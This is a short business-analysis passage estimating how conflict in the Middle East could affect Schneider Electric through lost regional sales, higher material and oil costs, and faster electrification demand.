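The conflict in the Middle East is more likely to affect Schneider through higher costs than through lost sales there. The region provided less than 5% of revenue in 2025, or under €2 billion. If sales there fell by a fifth, Schneider would lose less than €400 million of revenue in a year. At 28 cents of adjusted EBITA per euro of revenue, it would lose little more than €110 million of adjusted EBITA.

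A further rise in the cost of materials could easily do more harm. Raw materials added €330 million to Schneider's costs in the first half of 2026. Brent crude, the main international oil price, was $101.77 a barrel on October 5, according to ABC Bourse. Expensive oil raises the cost of transport and plastics and can push up interest rates by adding to inflation. Schneider could raise its prices to recover the money, but whether customers will pay depends on how scarce the equipment remains.

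Political tension can also increase demand. Blum argued in April that it, like AI, was speeding up the shift to electricity and could bring Schneider more business, Facilities Dive reported. Countries that import oil and gas have more reason to invest in power grids, heat pumps and electric transport when those fuels are expensive or supplies look insecure. Schneider would take years to see that benefit because utilities plan slowly, but it would face higher freight and material costs within months.
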